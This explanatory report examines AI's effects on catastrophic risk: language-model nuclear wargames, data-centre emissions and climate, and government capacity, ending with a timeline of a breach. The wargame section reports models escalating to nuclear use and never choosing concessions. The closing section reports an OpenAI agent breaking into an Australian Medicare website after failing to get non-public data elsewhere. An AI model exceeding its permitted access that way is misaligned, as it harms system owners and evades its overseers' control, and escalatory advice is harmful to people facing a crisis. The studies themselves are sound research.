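Researchers have tested how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. One model controlled all eight countries in each simulation. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, which was often sudden. The countries tended to build up their weapons, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

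In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed test with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 or so options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident.

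In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The percentages in the table are out of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or exceeded a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
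|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of its appearances in games with one. Against other models, it lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Still, a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have concluded that it was cautious.

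The rules probably account for some of the violence. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent, and it won outright if it gained enough. The models also received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, one of whom was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. A model that refused to make concessions may have been playing this game sensibly. The models might have used nuclear weapons much less if any nuclear use had counted as a defeat for both sides.

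Neither study had human players for comparison. Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But even human players know that nobody will die in a simulation. No nuclear-armed state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Payne suggests that fear may be part of the reason. Perhaps, too, no crisis since then has pushed leaders far enough to use one.

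For these reasons, the 95% figure is almost no guide to how likely a real president is to use nuclear weapons. It is better evidence of the advice a model might give. An officer who asked one of these models for options could receive a list that included limited nuclear strikes and omitted concessions. AI Frontiers objects that such studies give AI a role it does not have in practice, and Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. But militaries already use AI to support analysis and planning, so they have good reason to run these tests on the system they intend to use. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and those three differed too much from one another for anyone to assume that their successors would behave the same way.

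### Faster conventional war

AI can affect nuclear risk even if countries keep it out of their nuclear forces. A conventional army that uses AI to find and strike targets faster might defeat its enemy before the enemy's leaders have time to think. Leaders who expect this may prepare to use nuclear weapons earlier, or give commanders permission in advance to use them. Horowitz notes the counterargument that nuclear states already plan for rapid conventional defeat. Leaders also have a reason to resist delegating that decision, because they like to keep control of escalation.

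Conventional attacks can also hit nuclear forces, by design or by mistake. An American submarine hunting Chinese attack submarines might threaten one that carries nuclear missiles, and China could take this as the start of a disarming strike. AI that sped up the hunt would leave less time to clear up the misunderstanding. The danger is greatest where nuclear and conventional forces share bases or communications, because an attacker may not know what it has hit. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the case shows that nuclear-armed states will sometimes take this risk.

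According to Agahi, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, which greatly reduced the time targeting took. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. If a similar mistake led to a strike on a missile base, a nuclear-armed enemy could believe that the attacker was trying to disarm it.

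### What nuclear states are adopting

According to Arms Control Today, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to conventional forces and nuclear command systems. Most public examples involve warning, intelligence and conventional weapons, and governments disclose little about other uses.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other data to identify threats. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites a February 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, of how China uses AI to manage warships and language models to evaluate threats, and of its uncrewed systems for surveillance and attack. China is also expanding its nuclear arsenal, though this does not show that fear of American AI is the cause.

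Russia has gone furthest towards putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. It has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. Poseidon might strengthen Russia's second strike, since an enemy would struggle to find it and missile defence could not stop it. But nobody on board could question a mistaken order. The United States considered flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew and decided against it.

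A state that fears losing its leaders may automate the transfer of nuclear launch authority, as an older Soviet system called Perimeter shows. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and received no answer from the General Staff, it would pass that authority to local commanders. It did not use modern AI, and historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

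### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is an independent examination of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. Those assumptions are less reliable for AI models, whose behaviour can be hard to predict in situations unlike those in their training.

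A review is needed even with pledges to keep a human in control of launch decisions, because the pledges leave open whether an analyst may use AI to interpret satellite data and how long an officer must have to check the result. Reviewers would first have to find out where AI already affects nuclear decisions, including through intelligence and conventional systems that no nuclear commander controls. They could then trace what would happen if one tool failed. For example, if the same model supplied both the first warning and the supposed confirmation, they could require a separate source.

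A review can quickly become outdated if developers update the model. The people who understand the model may also lack clearance to see the nuclear plans. Publishing a review could reveal weaknesses to hackers, but keeping it secret does little to reassure a rival. Regular reviews by teams that include both AI and nuclear experts would solve some of these problems. Governments could also require a new review whenever someone replaces a model that affects nuclear warning.

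Arms Control Today proposes that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. It also calls on them to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. False alarms would then be less dangerous, whatever their cause, because leaders could wait for confirmation of a nuclear explosion instead of having to decide whether to trust a detector's warning. Abandoning these plans is easiest for a country whose submarines are safe at sea and hardest for one that fears losing its whole arsenal in the first few minutes of an attack.

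## Energy use, emissions and climate change

AI can speed up or slow down climate change. It can't cause it suddenly, as a false alarm might start a nuclear war, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere over decades. Data centres use electricity, much of it from fossil fuels. People use AI for tasks that lower emissions, such as running wind farms, and for tasks that raise them, such as finding oil. If AI makes economies grow faster, people will probably use more energy, but they may also get cheap clean energy sooner.

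### Emissions from data centres

Data centres used an estimated 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. In April 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by November the IEA had raised this projection to about 1,000 TWh and expected data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by 2030.

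The electricity figures can be converted to emissions in a few steps:

1. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, so in 2024 it was 485 / 1.17, or about 415 TWh.
2. IEA's *AI and climate change* puts their emissions at that time at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Dividing 180 by 415 gives 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.
3. At the same rate, 485 TWh caused about 210 million tonnes in 2025.
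4. If electricity gets no cleaner, 1,000 TWh will cause about 430 million tonnes in 2030.
5. If the IEA's 70% rise starts from the 2025 figure, emissions in 2030 will be about 360 million tonnes. This implies that each kilowatt-hour will be about a sixth cleaner than today.

The world emits about 35 billion tonnes a year by burning fuel. Data centres therefore caused about 0.6% of the total in 2025, and their emissions in 2030 would equal 1.0% to 1.2% of today's total. These figures overstate AI's share because they cover all computing, including video streaming and banking. But they leave out emissions from backup generators and chip manufacturing.

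The share of renewable energy that data centres actually use varies from place to place. In 2022 Google ran its northern European data centres on renewable energy more than 90% of the time, but its Asian ones less than 20% of the time, according to the United Nations University. Data-centre companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of the sector's electricity use. Such a contract can pay for a solar farm, but at night the data centre may still draw its power from coal or gas.

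Some American data centre developers are building their own gas plants because waiting for a grid connection would take too long. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers have to build them 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve. If the plants are 50% larger and the data centres run constantly, the plants would supply about 90 to 160 TWh a year. At a typical 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for gas, they would emit 35 to 63 million tonnes a year. Gas plants can last for decades, so some may still be running long after the chips they were built to power are obsolete.

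An average emissions rate can also misstate the effect of new demand. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh every year. Data centres will need roughly 100 TWh more each year, a tenth of that growth. If the renewable electricity they use would otherwise have replaced coal power, which emits about one kilogram per kilowatt-hour, their extra 515 TWh in 2030 would add about 515 million tonnes to world emissions. At the average rate implied for 2030, about 0.36 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it would add about 185 million tonnes. If AI companies instead paid for wind and solar farms that nobody else would have built, the increase could be close to zero.

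More efficient AI has not stopped this growth. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data-centre use. But agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query.

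### Emissions that AI could save

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimated that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They estimated that all data centres would emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes that year. Both estimates include other gases, such as methane, converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

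For each clean product, they rated how affordable, attractive and accessible it would be in 2035, with and without help from AI. They then used the sales history of similar technologies to turn these ratings into market shares. For electricity and transport, they also estimated how much AI could improve efficiency.

| Sector | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
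| Electricity | 1.8 | Get up to 20% more output from solar panels and wind turbines through better forecasting and grid management |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Make alternative proteins taste better, and perhaps cost no more than meat, so that their market share reaches 18–50% instead of 8–14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | Help people share vehicles, and make electric cars cheaper and easier to charge |

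These are all projections. More than half of the upper total comes from alternative proteins, on the assumption that food scientists solve problems of taste and price within a decade and that shoppers then change what they eat. The electricity estimate also looks optimistic. Software can recover power that grid operators turn away or that faults waste, but it can't increase the amount of sunlight, so a 20% gain would be possible only if losses were already large. The 20% improvement in wind power that Stern and colleagues mention from a DeepMind project was in the electricity's economic value, not the amount generated.

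The IEA's estimate is lower, at 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. It covers only existing AI applications and assumes that industry, transport and buildings adopt them widely, though the IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure this. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* puts the energy saved at 13.5 exajoules, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use today.

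The measured savings from AI come only from individual cases. Optimised heating and cooling can cut a building's energy use by around 10%, and better routes and driving can make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient. A forecasting model in Chile, up to 15% more accurate than earlier ones, lets grid operators use more wind power. It is uncertain whether whole industries can achieve similar gains. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, which supply much of the data AI needs. Many regulated utilities earn a return on what they spend on equipment, so they have little reason to buy software that would let them build less.

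The IEA projects data-centre emissions of about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Industry would have to achieve a quarter of the 1.4 billion tonnes of savings to offset them. In the IEA's faster-growth case (2025), data centres emit up to 500 million tonnes, and that share rises to 36%.

Even this comparison can mislead, because many of the tools that save energy are small, specialised models. The IEA notes that their energy footprint is typically many orders of magnitude below that of the largest general-purpose models. A government that limited the largest models could therefore keep most of the savings from existing tools. An assessment of whether advanced AI's emissions are worthwhile should count only the savings that advanced AI adds, for example by helping engineers to install such tools in factories that lack experts.

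### Uses that raise emissions

Oil companies use AI too. In 2019 Microsoft announced that its cloud and machine-learning tools could help ExxonMobil produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Burning a barrel of oil emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so if the extra output were all oil, burning it would emit about 7.8 million tonnes a year (50,000 × 365 × 0.43). That equals nearly 4% of the emissions of all the world's data centres in 2025.

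The net effect would be smaller, because extra oil lowers the price and other producers then sell less. If half of the new oil replaced oil from elsewhere, world emissions would rise by about 3.9 million tonnes. AI also helps oil and gas companies find methane leaks, so they can use it to cut emissions per barrel while producing more oil. Stern and colleagues left AI's effect on high-emission industries out of their estimate.

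They also left out rebound, which happens when a more efficient service becomes cheaper and people use more of it. If AI cut emissions per kilometre by 10% but people drove 20% further, total emissions would rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Self-driving cars could have a large rebound because passengers can work or sleep on the way. The IEA gives the example of people switching to them from public transport. Light vehicles emitted 3.2 billion tonnes in 2023. At that level, a 12.5% increase in driving would cancel the 0.4 billion tonne cut that Stern and colleagues expect from vehicle sharing.

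Rebound doesn't always cancel the whole saving. People whose homes become cheaper to heat may turn the thermostat up a little, but few will turn it up enough to use as much energy as before. If rebound cancelled 30% of the IEA's potential savings, industry would have to achieve 36% of them, instead of 25%, to offset data centres.

### Faster growth and cleaner energy

AI-driven economic growth could affect energy use and emissions more than data centres do. In economic modelling by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, AI raises world output by 1.3% to 3.8% by 2035. The IEA used this modelling to estimate that the extra growth would raise energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules. The top of that range is about what Japan uses in a year. If the fuel mix stayed the same, emissions would rise by roughly 0.3 to 0.9 billion tonnes a year.

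The IEA expects energy demand to rise less than output because most of the growth would be in knowledge-based services in rich countries, which can expand without a matching increase in materials such as steel. The range of 6 to 19 exajoules includes the 13.5 exajoules that AI might save, but the IEA warns against adding up its estimates because their scope and reliability differ too much.

The OECD's scenarios are modest compared with some forecasts. The IEA cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the economy grows by 18% a year after AI reaches human level. Since 2000, energy demand has grown a little over half as fast as output. At that ratio, 18% growth would raise energy demand by about 10% a year and multiply it by 2.7 in a decade. Energy producers probably couldn't expand supply that quickly, but they would have a strong reason to use every fuel available.

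Faster research could also make clean energy available sooner. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. At an American laboratory, AI predicted the properties of battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations, and one candidate might reduce a battery's lithium content by about 70%. Someone still has to test such a battery and build factories for it. Solar power is already cheap, and the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) reports that it contributed more to growth in world energy supply in 2025 than any other source. AI discoveries might therefore make more difference to cement or aviation, which lack cheap alternatives to fossil fuels.

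AI may speed up economic growth before it produces clean technology, and carbon dioxide accumulates in the meantime. Suppose that from 2030 AI-driven growth adds one billion tonnes of emissions a year, and that AI also leads to a technology that cuts three billion tonnes a year. If the technology arrives in 2040, the world will have emitted an extra 10 billion tonnes by then. Emissions will afterwards be two billion tonnes a year lower than without AI, which will offset the extra by 2045. If the technology arrives in 2060, the extra will reach 30 billion tonnes and won't be offset until 2075. AI eventually lowers total emissions in both cases, but in the second the world is warmer for decades than it would have been without AI, and some losses, such as melted ice sheets, would not reverse when emissions fell.

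Demand from AI companies could shorten the wait. Their planned purchases from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts a year later, though the IEA doesn't expect the first projects to start until around 2030. If these early orders make reactors cheaper, other buyers will benefit too.

### The chance of extreme warming

In the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, Evans (2026) reports that the IEA's November 2026 outlook has the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century and suggests that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. The greatest danger is that warming could turn out much higher than expected.

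The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. If AI saved 1.4 billion tonnes a year from 2035 to 2100, the total would be 91 billion tonnes, enough to prevent about 0.04°C of warming.

The table shows how this would change the chance of extreme warming. It assumes a central estimate of 2.5°C for 2100, with a 90% chance that warming will be between 1.8°C and 3.5°C. The estimates follow a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the hot side, with the same proportional spread in every row. The table also treats all greenhouse gases as carbon dioxide and holds each annual change constant for 65 years, which overstates the savings because they would shrink as the rest of the economy became cleaner.

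| Change from 2035 to 2100 | Billion tonnes a year | Central estimate of warming | Chance of more than 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.50°C | 0.94% |
| AI-driven growth, upper estimate | +0.9 | 2.53°C | 1.08% |
| No emissions from data centres | −0.35 | 2.49°C | 0.89% |
| All of the IEA's potential savings | −1.4 | 2.46°C | 0.75% |
| Upper estimate by Stern and colleagues | −5.4 | 2.34°C | 0.37% |

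The IEA's savings would lower the central estimate of warming by less than 2%, but they would cut the chance of passing 4°C by a fifth (only about 0.2 percentage points). A small shift in the middle of the curve makes a larger proportional difference at its far end. If the curve had a thicker tail, the starting risk would be higher and the proportional changes smaller.

Government policy matters more than any of these effects. In its 2025 outlook, the IEA projected about 2.5°C of warming if governments carried out their firm plans, and almost 3°C if they kept only the policies already in force. If the central estimate were 2.9°C, with the same proportional spread, the chance of passing 4°C would be about 5%, more than five times the starting figure. AI could therefore affect climate risk most by changing government policy, for example by making climate diplomacy easier or harder.

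### Food and war

Warming could contribute to a catastrophe by damaging harvests in several countries at once, although even 4°C would probably not kill everyone directly. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the four largest maize exporters, which together supply 87% of world exports, have almost no chance of all losing more than a tenth of their crop in the same year under today's climate. The annual chance rises to 7% with 2°C of warming and to 86% with 4°C. The researchers assumed that farmers would keep growing today's varieties in the same places, so AI that helped breeders develop heat-tolerant maize could lower the risk of simultaneous losses without reducing warming.

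Governments can worsen the effects of a poor harvest by restricting exports. Drought and heat destroyed about a third of Russia's wheat crop in 2010, and the government banned grain exports. The ban protected Russian buyers but raised prices for importing countries. If several exporters did the same in one year, people in poor countries could starve even though the world had enough grain to feed them.

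The link between warming and war is weaker. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues published the judgements of 11 specialists on climate and armed conflict, mostly conflict within countries. The specialists thought poverty and weak government mattered more than climate. On average, they saw a 13% chance that about 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance with about 4°C. If the chance rises steadily between those points, preventing 0.04°C of warming lowers it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

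Wars between nuclear powers are too rare for anyone to estimate the effect of climate from past cases, but climate change could plausibly contribute to one, for example through water shortages. India and Pakistan share the rivers of the Indus basin under a 1960 treaty. India suspended its participation in April 2025 after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, shortly before the two countries fought. Drought did not cause that crisis, but a serious water shortage would raise the stakes in the next one. AI's emissions could at most add slightly to this danger, while its effects on missile warning and targeting could affect such a crisis directly.

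### Solar geoengineering

A government alarmed by heat or crop failure might try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In the best-known method, aircraft release tiny particles about 20 kilometres up. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did something similar and cooled the world by roughly 0.5°C for a year or so. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $3.5 billion to set up and then $2.25 billion a year for its first 15 years. Many governments could already afford that, so one country could attempt it alone even if AI didn't lower the cost.

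AI could remove some technical obstacles. No existing aircraft can carry large loads to that height, and AI might help engineers design one. Fast AI climate models could also let a small team compare thousands of release plans without a national supercomputer. But a government might trust its model's rainfall forecast too much and act without consulting its neighbours. If the monsoon then failed, a neighbour might blame the programme and produce a different model to support its case, and nobody could quickly prove which model was right.

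The particles would fall out of the air within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as the cooling was needed. If a war or a pandemic grounded them, most of the warming the particles had offset would return within a decade or two, while the survivors were still recovering.

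## The capacity of governments to prevent and respond to catastrophes

Better forecasts, vaccines and warnings reduce the harm from a disaster only if governments can use them. State capacity is a government's ability to learn what is happening, decide what to do and carry it out. AI can improve one of these abilities without improving the others. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that used an AI model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results.

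### The three jobs in a pandemic

Officials tracking an outbreak need test results and hospital records from many places. In autumn 2020, English health officials left 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests out of their figures because a spreadsheet ran out of rows, and contact tracers heard about those cases late. AI that checked incoming data might have caught the error within hours, though an ordinary database would have prevented it.

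The United States had too few tests at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The kits that its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to state laboratories in early February 2020 were faulty, and federal rules stopped many other laboratories from using their own until 29 February. AI that analyses test results could not have helped where no tests had been done. South Korea had changed its law after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus to let officials approve tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first one on 4 February, when the country had fewer than 20 confirmed cases.

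AI can help ministers decide how to respond to an epidemic by running models and comparing options. In 2025, Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry cited modelling which suggested that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Faster analysis might have brought the decision forward, but ministers would still have had to choose how much economic and social harm to accept.

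Governments need people and supplies to carry out their decisions. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Software could have directed the masks to the hospitals that needed them most, but the stockpile held only about one for every 300 required.

| Job | Task | What AI could speed up | What would still limit the response |
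|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Counting cases | Matching records and finding errors | Number of tests, laws on sharing patients' data |
| Deciding | Choosing restrictions | Modelling and summarising evidence | Legal powers, disagreement over acceptable costs |
| Carrying out | Tracing contacts | Scheduling calls and translating messages | Staff, people's willingness to answer |
| Carrying out | Supplying masks and vaccines | Forecasting demand and planning deliveries | Stocks, factories, nurses |
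| Carrying out | Paying people to stay at home | Checking claims | Budget, authority to pay, accurate records |

Saving a few days can matter a great deal early in an outbreak. Suppose a government takes two days to compile reports, three to model its options, seven to decide and ten to put the decision into effect. If AI made the first two steps instant, the response would take 17 days instead of 22. If infections double every three days, there would be about a third as many when the response was in place. But the government would gain nothing if ministers still waited for their usual weekly meeting or if masks arrived no earlier.

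### Trials of AI assistants in the British civil service

Britain has published some of the most detailed results on AI in government. Its largest trial gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a 7.5-hour working day. About 17% noticed no clear saving, and 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

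These savings are people's own estimates. Each person chose a range, and the researchers used its midpoint, counting the highest category as an hour. Only 7,115 people replied to the survey. If those who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average would have been about nine minutes. That assumption is pessimistic, but people who like a tool may be more willing to answer questions about it.

The Government Digital Service itself advised readers to consider the figures alongside other research on the value of such estimates. UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025) records that ministers called the trial's method "robust" when they presented the trial to Parliament in June 2025.

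The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, looked more closely at what its staff did with the time. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of them for volunteers and the rest for randomly chosen staff. For a week, participants recorded in a diary how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as a loss if participants didn't use the result or did the task only because they had Copilot.

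| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Main evidence | Survey with 7,115 replies | Diaries, with a 32% response rate |
| Comparison with non-users | None | Six interviewed, five observed doing tasks |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most kinds of task, losses on some |
| Effect on productivity | 63% of users thought theirs would fall without Copilot | No evidence of improvement |

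The department's staff reported saving the most time on written work, while scheduling meetings and making images took longer with Copilot. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, people produced slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed corrections. Colleagues without licences noticed no improvement in the productivity of those who had them.

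The evaluation could have missed a modest productivity gain from Copilot, because it had no proper control group and did not measure the department's output. It also provides little evidence about emergencies. Of the 1,424 tasks in the diaries, 39% involved summarising meetings or messages or writing emails, and only 3% were data analysis. In the larger trial, policy teams found that Copilot struggled with nuance and conflicting sources, both common in the evidence on a new disease.

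Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, uses the history of factory electrification to explain why useful tools may not improve an organisation's results. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s, when managers rearranged the machines instead of using one motor to turn the old central shaft. Similarly, if a briefing waits three days for approval, drafting it half an hour faster does not, in practice, get it to the minister any sooner.

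The AI in these trials is also much less capable than the agents available in December 2026, which can complete whole jobs. A tool can be out of date by the time its evaluation is published. The Department for Business and Trade published its *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) on 28 September, 18 months after officials finished testing Redbox, an AI assistant developed within government.

### The adoption gap

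In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is adopting AI too slowly to deal with the dangers AI will create. Agencies have few technical experts and old computer systems. They must also follow complicated purchasing rules, whereas a criminal group can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Agency staff have little reason to risk trying new tools, because they gain little if a tool works and may be blamed if it fails. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI.

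A fixed delay in adopting AI can leave agencies further behind as AI improves. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every year and agencies use models that are two years old. When the best models can do eight-hour tasks, the agencies' models can do two-hour ones. Two years later, the best models can do 32-hour tasks and the agencies' models can do eight-hour ones. The ratio is still four to one, but the difference has grown from six hours to 24. If task length doubled every six months instead, the same two-year delay would make the ratio 16 to one.

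The gap is uneven across agencies. Vaintrob reports that, as of early 2025, the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, and civilian agencies, including those responsible for health and disaster relief, shared the rest. But the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed had more than doubled in the previous year, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that three consecutive administrations have prioritized adoption.

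Official figures can also miss what staff do on their own. In 2025 Hill's organisation, the think tank Re:State, asked 1,265 British civil servants about AI. Thirty per cent used it at work, and 59% of those, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, sometimes used tools that their department had not supplied. In an emergency, a minister might therefore rely on AI-written analysis without knowing it, and officials might put confidential data into a system that nobody had checked.

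Vaintrob expects that a government that has put off using AI will rush to buy it after a crisis, with little time for testing and few staff who understand it. She recommends safeguards simple enough for agencies to keep using under pressure, and teams of outside AI experts the government could call in. She also recommends preparing private or foreign alternatives for essential functions in case the government becomes largely ineffective.

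A commenter on the forum version of *The AI Adoption Gap* objected that Vaintrob's proposals could make the government more dependent on AI. Vaintrob accepts that adoption has serious dangers, including sabotage, unsafe systems and rival countries speeding up their own programmes in response. But agencies that refuse to adopt AI now would still become dependent on it if a crisis later forced them to use it. A health agency could reduce the risks of both rushed adoption and dependence by introducing AI gradually in routine work and regularly practising an emergency response without it.

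### Losing staff and skills

AI could also weaken governments that adopt it successfully. If AI did 40% of an agency's routine work, a finance ministry might cut the agency's staff from 100 to 60. The agency would still produce as much in a normal year, but in a pandemic it would have 40 fewer people to visit care homes, run vaccination centres or telephone hospitals, and AI could do little of that work.

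Governments do not always know which staff they need. In February 2025, as part of general spending cuts, the United States dismissed up to 350 employees of the agency that maintains its nuclear weapons, then reversed nearly all the dismissals within days. The agriculture department also dismissed people working on bird flu, then tried to rehire them. Managers who expect AI to replace their staff could make the same mistake and discover it only when an emergency begins.

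Such cuts can also discourage the people who remain. Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (July 2026) criticised an "AI-enabled" restructure at the Department for Business and Trade, the same department that had found no evidence of higher productivity. It argued that the government should reform the civil service with its staff instead of imposing changes on them.

Officials who keep their jobs may lose the ability to work without AI. The best evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before they began using it. The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall. If government analysts lost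 skills in a similar way, an agency would be less able to cope when a cyberattack or long power cut forced it to work without AI.

### Depending on a few suppliers

Most governments cannot build the strongest AI models and have to buy access from a handful of companies. Vaintrob warns that these companies could use their position to avoid oversight or influence policy, particularly if a government lacks its own experts to judge their products. For example, a health ministry that relied on a company's model for hospital planning during an outbreak would find it hard to penalise that company.

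Governments' dependence on AI companies already extends to military operations. According to Wall Street Journal reports cited by Brookings, the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude to help with the 2026 attack on Venezuela in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. The department had access to the model through a contract with another company, Palantir. Under such an arrangement, a fault or a dispute at either company could interrupt the service.

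Agencies that share a supplier can also lose their AI systems at the same time. Suppose three agencies each lose their AI system 1% of the time. If they use unrelated suppliers, all three systems will be down at once about one millionth of the time. If they use the same supplier, all three could be down together 1% of the time, or three to four days a year. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, airlines and emergency call centres in several countries. AI did not cause that outage, but AI suppliers also update their systems for many customers at once.

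Keeping a second supplier, or a model that the government can run on its own computers, would reduce the danger. Both cost money every year, and agencies under pressure to cut spending may see them as waste until they need them.

### The Medicare breach

A government's first job is to learn what is happening, which is harder when a private company holds the information. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions. The government learned of the breach nearly three months later.

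Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
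| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the website has a security flaw | 88 |
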